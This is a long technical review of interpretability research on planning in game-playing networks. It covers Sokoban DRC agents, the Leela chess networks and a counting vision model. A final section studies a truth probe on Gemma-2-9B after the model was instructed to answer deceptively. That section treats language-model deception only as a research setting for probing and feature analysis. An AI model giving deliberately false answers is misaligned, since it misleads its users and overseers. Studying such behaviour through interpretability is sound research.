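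Whether the path activations represent value is only partly settled. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which estimates how good each action is in a given state. Targets support activation, obstacles reduce it, and competition favours the stronger route. But the activations don't measure reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, yet a route's length does not in itself weaken its activations. Shorter routes usually win because they connect the target to the box sooner. The competition also has built-in biases, such as favouring down over right when two routes are equally good.

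Under a strict reading of the 2024 definition, this is not quite search, because DRC doesn't select the plan with the highest predicted value. That reading may be too strict, since breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, doesn't compute a score for each route either. It finds a shortest path by exploring evenly in all directions and stopping at the first route that reaches the goal. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a preference that depends on timing counts as a value.

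This mechanism may also explain the negative results from 2024. A probe for a plan's value could fail if the choice between routes depends on which one connects first. A* expands positions one at a time, whereas DRC extends many routes at once, so DRC's thinking time should depend more on the length of a route than on the number of positions A* expands. This fits the earlier finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that levels requiring more thinking time tend to have longer optimal solutions.

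The examples of competition and pruning each follow one box to a target. Sokoban is harder than routing a single box because a good route for one box may trap another. These examples don't show whether DRC compares complete solutions for all four boxes. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimization. That conclusion depends on treating path activations as a learned value function, so it is less secure than the account of how routes grow and compete.

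### Two candidate moves in Leela

Cruz tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play, using puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to give the next two moves on each branch a probability of at least 70%. One branch had to be the principal variation, neither could rely on an obvious checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two branches had to land on four different squares. These and a few other conditions reduced about four million puzzles to 609.

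The branches are labelled A and B, and the squares where their moves land are labelled 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B. For each puzzle, Cruz found an altered board on which both first moves are still legal but Leela rates them much lower. Patching a square from that board then shows which branch the square supports.

Patching 1B consistently made Leela more likely to choose branch A, and patching 1A favoured branch B. This is unsurprising, since the competing moves land on 1A and 1B. Patching 3B also often made branch A more likely, and patching 3A often favoured branch B, so what Leela stores on the square of a later move affects its choice between two present moves. The attention head L12H12 also appeared to carry information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, but little between the branches.

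This result comes closer to the definition of search than a result about a single line does. Leela seems to have two candidate moves, each supported by information about the moves that would follow it. The selection step may be very simple. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one candidate raises the probability of the other. The two branches need not interact before the output.

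However, the results are averages over puzzles. Suppose Leela looked ahead only along branch A in half of the puzzles and only along branch B in the rest. Patching 3A would then matter in one half and patching 3B in the other, and the averages would show both effects even though Leela never looked ahead along both branches in the same puzzle. Counting the puzzles in which both squares matter would test this. The patching results Cruz shows also come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

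### Tracing moves through sparse features

A different method supports the idea that Leela computes candidate moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a larger Leela network than the one used by Cruz and by Jenner and colleagues. Each of its layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. For each part, they trained a replacement that approximates its output with 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any one square.

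To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and connect pairs in which removing the earlier feature changes the later one. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples has the same winning idea as the example puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes features for a rook attack at h4, and a feature in the last layer carries information from h4 back to g6. The pathway also includes information that Black's pawn defends g6. This is only one position, but it shows in more detail the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described in another network. The pawn's defence of g6 is a fact about the current board, so it doesn't establish that BT4 represents the pawn capturing the knight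 as a future move.

To compare the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves, Lin and colleagues take the 100 most influential features for each and compute

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set.

If the sets share x features, the overlap is x / (200 − x). The last column shows the approximate number of shared features, calculated from the average overlap using this formula.

| Positions | Overlap | Shared features |
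|---|---|---|
| Random features, as a baseline | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |
| One clear favourite | 1.63% | 3 |
| All positions | 7.05% | 13 |
| Two nearly equal moves | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

Lin and colleagues also measure how strongly features affect one another. Cohesion is the average relative change in a pathway's later features when they remove one of its earlier features. Coupling is the same measure between two different pathways. In positions with a clear favourite, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%. They conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

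The figures suggest that different moves depend on largely separate computations, but this is a weaker claim than that BT4 searches. A clear favourite here means a lead of at least 80 percentage points, which leaves the second move with a probability of at most 10%, so BT4 may have analysed that move very little. The network also computes each move's score from the two squares involved, so moves between different squares should depend on different information even without search. A network that scored every move from a shallow pattern on its own squares could also have low overlap and low coupling. The pathways would be evidence of search only if those of both candidates contained information about the moves that would follow.

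The replacements also reproduce each part's output imperfectly. They explain more than 60% of its variance but are less accurate for attention in the middle layers, so a pathway can miss some of the information that passes between squares there.

In another of their examples, BT4 makes a mistake. White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing the feature that marks this pawn raises it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn leads BT4 to evaluate White's position as secure and play too cautiously.

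The close match between 91.7% and 90.6% shows that the feature marks the pawn, but it doesn't explain why the pawn matters. The proposed explanation depends on other features, and editing those had much smaller effects. For example, suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues found many such mistakes in the original Leela network. They used a logit lens, a method that shows which move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps that Leela's output stage relies on, and read off the move probabilities.

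These early choices form recognisable policies. In a tournament between them, the policy read after layer 10 reached an Elo rating of 1,082, the one after the penultimate layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268. But in some puzzles, the correct move appears in an intermediate layer and the final output is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and their companion set consists of 8,648 of them.

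In 87.3% of these cases the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 97.0% of cases, Leela's value head gives the position after the correct move a higher value than the position after Leela's move.

Patching, probing and ablation all find signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, which counts against the explanation that look-ahead fails on them. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing the one attention weight in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. In one puzzle, zeroing that one weight lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

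That example shows that a mechanism can be causally active without determining the output. Disrupting it changes the log odds of the correct move, but Leela plays a wrong move whether or not the mechanism is intact. A researcher who assumed that the look-ahead they had found controlled Leela's play would predict the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles.

It is less certain that look-ahead produced the solutions in the intermediate layers. Most of the correct moves are checks (76.9%) or captures (77.9%), and the intermediate layers tend to favour aggressive moves, so some of the early solutions could come from that tendency. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on the forgotten puzzles in which patching shows look-ahead and the penultimate layer still ranks the correct move first. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead through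 that weight was necessary for those solutions. In the rest, other heads may carry the same information, or the network may rank the move first without it.

#### Is the mistake in the training objective?

Leela was trained to match a tree search's visits, not to solve puzzles. If the search favoured the quiet move, the final layer would only be doing what it was trained to do. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4% of puzzles. By the measure used in training, the penultimate layer was closer to the search's visits than the final layer was in 77.5% of puzzles.

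The training objective would therefore have favored the sacrifice if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a preference for safe play that works in ordinary positions and applied it where it does harm. The last layer is still useful overall, since it adds almost 600 Elo points. In the complete engine, external search can solve the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more computation than with the penultimate layer's policy.

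### Does steering identify the cause?

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the policy at each layer values safety. For a concept c, such as the safety of one's own king as scored by Stockfish 8, let Δc_m be the change that move m would cause. The preference of the policy at layer ℓ is the average change, weighted by the probability π_ℓ(m) that the policy gives to each move:

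Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m.

Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent or expose the opposing king, while late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered against this trend. They calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the full network's preference for a concept, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and pushed the activations along it or against it. The largest improvement came from making Leela respond less to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer. This edit raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose its strength. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Fifty random directions, tested the same way, did much worse.

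This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. The direction came from ordinary games, not the puzzles, and reducing Leela's emphasis on safety improved the solve rate for all four safety-related concepts, as the researchers expected.

But an edit can correct a mistake without reversing its cause. Suppose the solution to a puzzle is a sacrifice, and Leela's final scores are 2.0 for the sacrifice and 2.6 for a quiet move. Any edit that adds 1 to the score of every sacrifice will solve the puzzle, whether the sacrifice scored lower because of a bias toward safe moves, a bias toward common moves or a calculation error. Since the solutions to these puzzles are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, making Leela more aggressive should help in all these cases.

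The results on the general set suggest that this happened to some extent. The edit solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles there, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. In total, it solved 519 new puzzles and lost 129 that Leela had solved before. Together with the original solve rate, these figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. The edit therefore solved roughly 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved, so almost half of its successes were on puzzles with no earlier solution to override.

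The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles is some evidence of a specific effect, but these puzzles may also be easier to recover. If the correct move is already ranked near the top, a smaller increase in its probability will put it first. Comparing forgotten and never-solved puzzles in which the correct move starts with the same probability would remove this advantage.

Random directions are also a limited control, because few of them would favour sacrifices. They show only that disturbing Leela is not enough to produce the effect. A stricter control would be a direction that makes checks and captures more likely without changing how Leela evaluates safety. Steering with some of the other Stockfish concepts also had larger effects than steering with random directions, although the safety concepts had the largest and most consistent effects.

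Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how Leela implements the preference for safety, but their results narrow down where to look. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still preferred after the final layer's attention part, so only that layer's feed-forward part can override it. A researcher could look there for the components that lower the correct move's score, test whether they respond to danger, and remove them. If the preference for safety causes the forgetting, removing these components should restore the forgotten solutions but do little for puzzles that no layer had solved.

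## What can be checked in a game, and how far the findings generalize

Using the rules of chess and Sokoban, along with programs that compute the best play, researchers can prove that the knight move wins in the example puzzle, measure a network's playing strength, compare a decoded move with the best line, and check after an edit whether the agent solved the level by the long route.

None of these checks shows which internal variables a network uses. If a probe decodes "rook to h4" from Leela's activations, an engine can confirm that this is the best third move. But the probe might have derived the move from other information that Leela stores, so the engine can't confirm that Leela considered it.

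A network's design occasionally guarantees what a layer contains, as in Pálsson and Björnsson's autoencoder, but the designs of Leela and DRC do not. An explanation of how they work therefore needs other support, and a correct prediction about behaviour that was not used to construct the explanation is good support.

### Predicting new behaviour

DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an agent that could wait at a smaller penalty should do that instead of circling, while stalling for about as many steps in total. They trained new versions of DRC for 800 million steps with an extra action, standing still. The penalty for each move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version.

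As the penalty for standing still shrank, the retrained agents stood still more often, and the total number of stalling steps stayed roughly constant. If the circles had been accidents, most of them should have remained. But an agent that stalls for any reason should prefer the way with the smaller penalty, so the retraining experiment is better evidence that DRC stalls deliberately than that it stalls to plan. The researchers also made the original agent wait for N steps just before it would have walked a circle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as it had without the intervention for at least 30 steps.

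Taufeeque and colleagues' later account of DRC's path channels, which store the routes of boxes and the agent, leads to a less obvious prediction. They inferred that DRC chooses whichever route connects a box to a target first, whatever its length. To test this, they wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. DRC completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill in and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. A network that simply favored short routes would have chosen the shorter one both times. But they tested only a single level. Also, both routes in the first test had two squares left, so something other than timing must have decided the choice. The researchers attribute it to the longer route arriving with higher activation.

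They tested the pruning of bad routes on a larger sample. In 512 levels, they found steps where the activation of a planned square fell by more than half next to a square with negative activation. They then made the negative value positive and checked whether the planned square kept its activation. It did so in 85.1 ± 5.0% of cases for channels that store long-term plans and 48.9 ± 3.3% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions.

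### Larger boards

If DRC builds a route one square at a time, the same process should work on boards larger than the 10 by 10 ones it was trained on. Its final layers accept only one board size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small readout that works on any size. On medium-difficulty levels, the readout chooses the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time. They left the rest of the network unchanged and ran the modified network on levels from public collections.

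| Board size | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 in both directions | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| More than 10 in one direction | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| More than 10 in both directions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

Larger boards often have more boxes too, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of size alone. A cleaner test used levels with a zigzag corridor of adjustable length. DRC solved these levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones, however much computation time it had.

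The *Path Channels* study suggests a reason. On large boards, the activations in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and the plan can't extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore applied a constant multiplier to the weights that update the hidden state, without retraining the network.

A simplified example shows why the size of the constant matters. Suppose each new square gets 80% of the activation of the square before it. After 30 squares, 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, and 29% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows with every square and is about 30 times as strong after 30 squares. In DRC, the activations can't grow without limit, but weights that are too strong might still prevent the network from dropping bad routes.

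The paper is inconsistent about which constant worked. Its main text reports that the network solved a 40 by 40 level with a factor of 1.4. Its appendix reports that the network solved such a level, and zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, with a factor of 1.2. The appendix also reports that with a factor of 1.4, the network got stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 level while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The appendix describes the experiment in more detail, so 1.2 is probably the right figure.

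A change that the researchers derived from their explanation let the network solve a board with 16 times the area of those it trained on, which random damage would be very unlikely to do. But this change applied to all the weights acting on the hidden state, and scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well. If those kernels were the whole mechanism, scaling them alone should have been enough. The result is therefore better evidence that fading causes the failures than that the researchers have identified every part involved in building a route.

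Taufeeque and colleagues also report that they can't predict when DRC will leave one box and start on another, and that moving the agent's starting position by one square can change its plan for no apparent reason. A demanding test of their explanation would be to write it as a separate program, run it on new levels and count how often it makes the same moves as DRC.

### From chess puzzles to ordinary positions

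Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their 900,000 puzzles after filtering. Even before filtering, the puzzles were unusual, because Lichess generates them by searching human games for interesting positions in which only one move keeps the advantage. In an ordinary position, several moves may be about equally good.

This selection does not weaken the claim that Leela looks ahead in some positions. One convincing case would establish that claim, so it makes sense to search where such cases are most likely. The selection does matter for claims about how often Leela looks ahead, or how much its play depends on doing so.

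For example, zeroing a single attention weight in L12H12 had a large effect in more than 10% of the selected puzzles, or at least 2,250 of the original 900,000 (0.25%). The experiment did not cover the 877,500 puzzles that were not selected, so the share across all 900,000 could be close to 0.25% or many times higher.

It is tempting to correct for the selection by reweighting, since filtering favoured puzzles in which the first two moves share a target, and the effects are stronger in these. Suppose again that patching the 3rd move's target lowers the log odds by 2.1 in these puzzles and by 0.8 in the others, which gives the average of 1.88 after filtering. With the original share of 47%, the average would be

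0.47 × 2.1 + 0.53 × 0.8 = 1.41.

This would be the average over all the puzzles only if filtering changed nothing except that share, and it almost certainly changed more. Many of the unfiltered puzzles with a shared target may be simple exchanges that the weak network can also solve, while those left after filtering are mostly difficult sacrifices. The effect in shared-target puzzles could therefore be much smaller before filtering.

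Requiring Leela to solve each puzzle adds another bias, because it excludes cases where look-ahead doesn't determine the move, such as Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles. Cruz's test of two competing lines was far more selective, using only about 0.015% of the available puzzles.

The same experiments would be harder to run on random positions from ordinary games. Without a single best line, there is no obvious 3rd move to patch or probe for, though a researcher could let Leela play both sides for a few moves and use the moves it chooses. In quiet positions, there may also be no small change to the board that ruins the best move, and dropping those positions would again bias the sample towards tactical ones. It would help to report how many positions are dropped at each stage.

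### Handcrafted and standard Sokoban levels

Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban edits on handcrafted levels, which are better for finding out whether an edit can control the agent at all. Taufeeque and colleagues used standard hard levels, which are better for measuring how often an edit does so when the agent has good reason to do something else.

However, the standard medium and hard levels are harder than typical levels. Guez and colleagues created these sets by keeping only levels that increasingly well-trained DRC networks could not solve. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels but 76.6% of the medium ones. Its usual behaviour in training is therefore closer to its behaviour on the unfiltered levels, which neither team used for its main editing experiments.

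Each handcrafted set of 200 levels also contains only 25 designs, so its levels aren't independent. If all versions of a design succeeded or failed together, the 80.6% success rate for box routes at layer 3 would have a margin of error (two standard errors) of about 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for 200 independent levels. Random vectors succeeded only 4.1% of the time, so even with the wider margin, the edits clearly worked on levels of this kind. The 24,000 edits on hard levels aren't fully independent either, because the hard set contains only about 3,400 levels.

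A useful intermediate sample would be unfiltered levels where A* finds two solutions of similar length. The researchers would not have designed these levels around their hypothesis, but an edit could still succeed without ruining the agent's position.

### Repeating the Sokoban analysis

Giving the same problem to other investigators is a modest test of generality. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave it to six agents built on language models. These worked in Station, an environment where agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave them a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans that guide its behaviour. The six agents had no web access and did not receive the results of Bush and colleagues.

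Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings: four from probing, four about how plans develop and three from interventions. A finding counted as recovered if the agents' final report stated something substantially similar and gave evidence for it. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (75.8%) over three runs. They recovered more of the probing findings than of the other two kinds, and they missed the finding that DRC plans forward from boxes and backward from targets.

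The Station agents reproduced most of the Sokoban findings, but this is limited evidence that the findings are correct. Chung is an author of both papers, and the score measures agreement with the original, so a well-supported result that contradicted it would count as a miss. The original paper came out in 2025 and may have been in the language models' training data. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain the score, because other research systems that used some of the same models recovered only 6.1 to 19.2% of the findings. Recovery also depends on how the system is set up, so a missed finding is not a failed replication. When Du and Chung removed a supervising agent and regular self-assessments from Station, recovery fell to 57.9%.

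### Other seeds and other Leela networks

Retraining a network from different random starting weights (a different seed) tests whether a finding is an accident of one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC networks trained from different seeds. They replaced inspection by eye with an automatic rule, which labels a channel if its activations predict a type of future movement with an AUC above 0.95. On the original network, the rule agreed fairly well with their hand-made labels for box and agent channels (F1 of 73.7%).

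In each of the four new networks, the rule found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All four also had kernels that extend routes forward and backward, and most showed the pattern of competition between directions. The kernels are stronger evidence than the channel labels. The rule selects channels because they predict movement, so the labels show only that the information can be read from those channels. The rule doesn't use the weights, so selecting channels this way didn't guarantee that the kernels would have this form. The researchers did not edit or ablate channels in the new networks, so the causal results come only from the original one.

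The chess findings have had less of this kind of testing. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all studied the same Leela network. With 22,500 puzzles, the margin of error on an average effect can be as small as 0.04, but it reflects variation between puzzles, not between networks. A second network trained in the same way might store future moves on other squares, or spread the function of L12H12 over several heads.

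The closest thing to a replication is the pathway that Lin and colleagues traced in BT4, the larger Leela network. It resembles the original finding, but they traced it in a single position and did not repeat the patching experiments over thousands of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a chess transformer of similar design and strength, which another group trained to play without search, may also look ahead, but they did not test it.

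### Other architectures and another game

Both Sokoban teams also studied networks with different architectures. The two numbers in a DRC's name are its number of layers and its number of ticks per action. A ResNet is a convolutional network with no memory, so it computes everything from scratch at each step.

| Network | Can probes read future movements? | Do edits work? |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mostly in the short term | Not tested |
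| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes, better for agent paths than for box routes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in some of the later layers | Yes, at some layers |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Yes | Not tested |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Yes | Yes, very well at the first layer |
| DRC(3,3) in Mini PacMan | Partly, after a change of label | Not tested |

DRC(1,1) is the smallest recurrent network of the group. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe predicts its box directions with an F1 of 72.3%, but does worse on distant moves than the probe on DRC(3,3). Its plans improve when it waits, and waiting removes about 60% of its early circles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). These results suggest that DRC(1,1) plans in a similar way to DRC(3,3), but not as far ahead.

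Bush and colleagues studied DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), each after 100 million steps of training. Given five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solves an extra 5.3% of medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solves only 0.8% more. The smaller gain might be due to chance, although DRC(1,9)'s plans also become more accurate during those steps. In DRC(9,1), the best layer for reading a plan is again different from the best layer for changing it. Probes read box directions somewhat better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to box routes work much better at layer 6.

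The same information can be read from both teams' ResNets, but the teams provide different amounts of causal evidence. In the 9-block network, a probe that reads every layer at once predicts box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, while a probe on the best single layer reaches 63.9%. Waiting doesn't improve the plan, as expected for a network without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues call this plan representation causal in their introduction but support the claim only with probes.

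Bush and colleagues edited their 24-block ResNet using probe vectors at four times their normal strength. Box directions become easier to read until about layer 10 and agent directions until about layer 16, yet the edits work very well at the first layer. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first layer and refines it later. But if the convolutions in a block cover 3 by 3 squares, as in DRC, the first block can combine information from an area of only about 5 by 5 squares, too small to work out many routes on the board. The edit might instead change how later layers interpret the board, for example by making a square seem blocked. That would change the agent's route even if the first layer contained no plan.

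Mini PacMan tests generalization further because it is a different game from Sokoban. The agent moves through a 13 by 13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) network on it and first probed for the same agent-direction label as in Sokoban, but found little sign of it. After trying other labels, they found that probes could predict whether the agent would step onto a square within the next 16 steps. Probes that also had to predict the direction did much better with a 3 by 3 patch as input than with a single square.

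The original label may have failed because it covers the whole rest of the episode. In Mini PacMan, new food and ghosts appear whenever the agent clears the maze, so where it goes much later depends on events it can't foresee. This explanation is reasonable, but it needs testing on a separately trained network because Bush and colleagues chose the 16-step label after others had failed. Even with the 16-step label, the probe scores were fairly low. They describe the results as preliminary and suggest that their labels only correlate with whatever the agent uses to plan.

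### Why board networks are easier to edit

Much of this work depends on the match between the networks' activations and the board. In DRC, a channel that represents "a box will move right from here" does so on every square, so a researcher who wants to change the plan for one square knows where to make the edit. But the match isn't always exact. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, many channels store information about a square at a position one or two squares away, and the researchers had to estimate each channel's shift to read it correctly.

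Leela's activations and attention weights are tied to squares too. Its input also marks which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, and always shows the board from the point of view of the player to move. A head that follows knight moves can therefore work in the same way for White and Black. However, one component adjusts the attention weights based on the whole board, so the weight from h4 to g6 can depend on a piece on another square. Zeroing that weight still stops the head from carrying information from h4 to g6, but the contents of those two squares may not explain why the weight was large.

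A language model's activations belong to words or word fragments rather than to squares on a board. None of them is reserved for a plan to end a sentence with a particular word, or for an intention to deceive. The researcher has to find where such information is stored, and it may move as the text grows. The labels are also less definite, because a text can usually continue in many acceptable ways. Bush and colleagues note that the assumption of one place per concept will also fail for some other agents, such as fully connected networks that control simulated robots, where they would have to probe an entire layer at once.

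### A vision model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that outside games, too, the activations that carry readable information can differ from those that affect the output. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The network divides each image into patches, and the researchers aligned the shapes with the patches, so the images resemble a board with pieces on some squares. The network also has a CLS token, an additional list of activations that collects information from the whole image for the final answer.

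One study compared probes for the count with activation patching between images that contained different numbers of shapes. In one test, activations from an image patch showing a square were copied from an image with two shapes to the same square in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two. Both patches showed the same square, so the answer would not have changed if the activations had described only what was in the patch.

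| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Each property therefore occurs without the other. The middle-layer patches are the more surprising case, because a researcher who used probes to decide where to intervene might have ignored them. But the probe has to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only has to push the answer from one to two. A patch could do this by storing only that there is something else in the image, without storing the count. In further examples with three and four shapes, patching often raised the answer without restoring the right number, which fits this explanation.

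The architecture partly explains the result for the final layers. The answer comes from the CLS token, so after the last layer the object patches cannot affect the output, whatever they contain. Leela's output stage, by contrast, uses all 64 squares. The study also covers only one trained network and 20 pairs of images for patching, although Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in all 20 pairs.

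### Splitting a language-model probe into features

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even if much of the information the probe uses does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, investigated this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that was told to answer deceptively and then asked to judge factual statements true or false. They started with an existing truth probe whose direction was known to affect the model's answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features.

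They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking was by how heavily the probe weights each feature, measured as |w · d|, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the feature's direction. The other was by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features in the first ranking were also in the top 100 of the second, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

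The researchers then removed equally large sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers when the set had 16 features, and 27% when it had 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own output much more than removing the shared ones (a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05), but changed fewer of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the changes.

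The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The 6% figure also partly reflects how the researchers ranked the probe's features. A feature with a large weight seldom affects the probe's output if it is rarely active. When they accounted for activity and selected the features that contributed most to the probe's output, removing 16 of them changed 17.6% of answers.

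The shared features have an advantage too, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. Comparing them with an equal number of features chosen only for that influence would show whether the probe helps find the features that matter or whether the sensitivity ranking is enough by itself.
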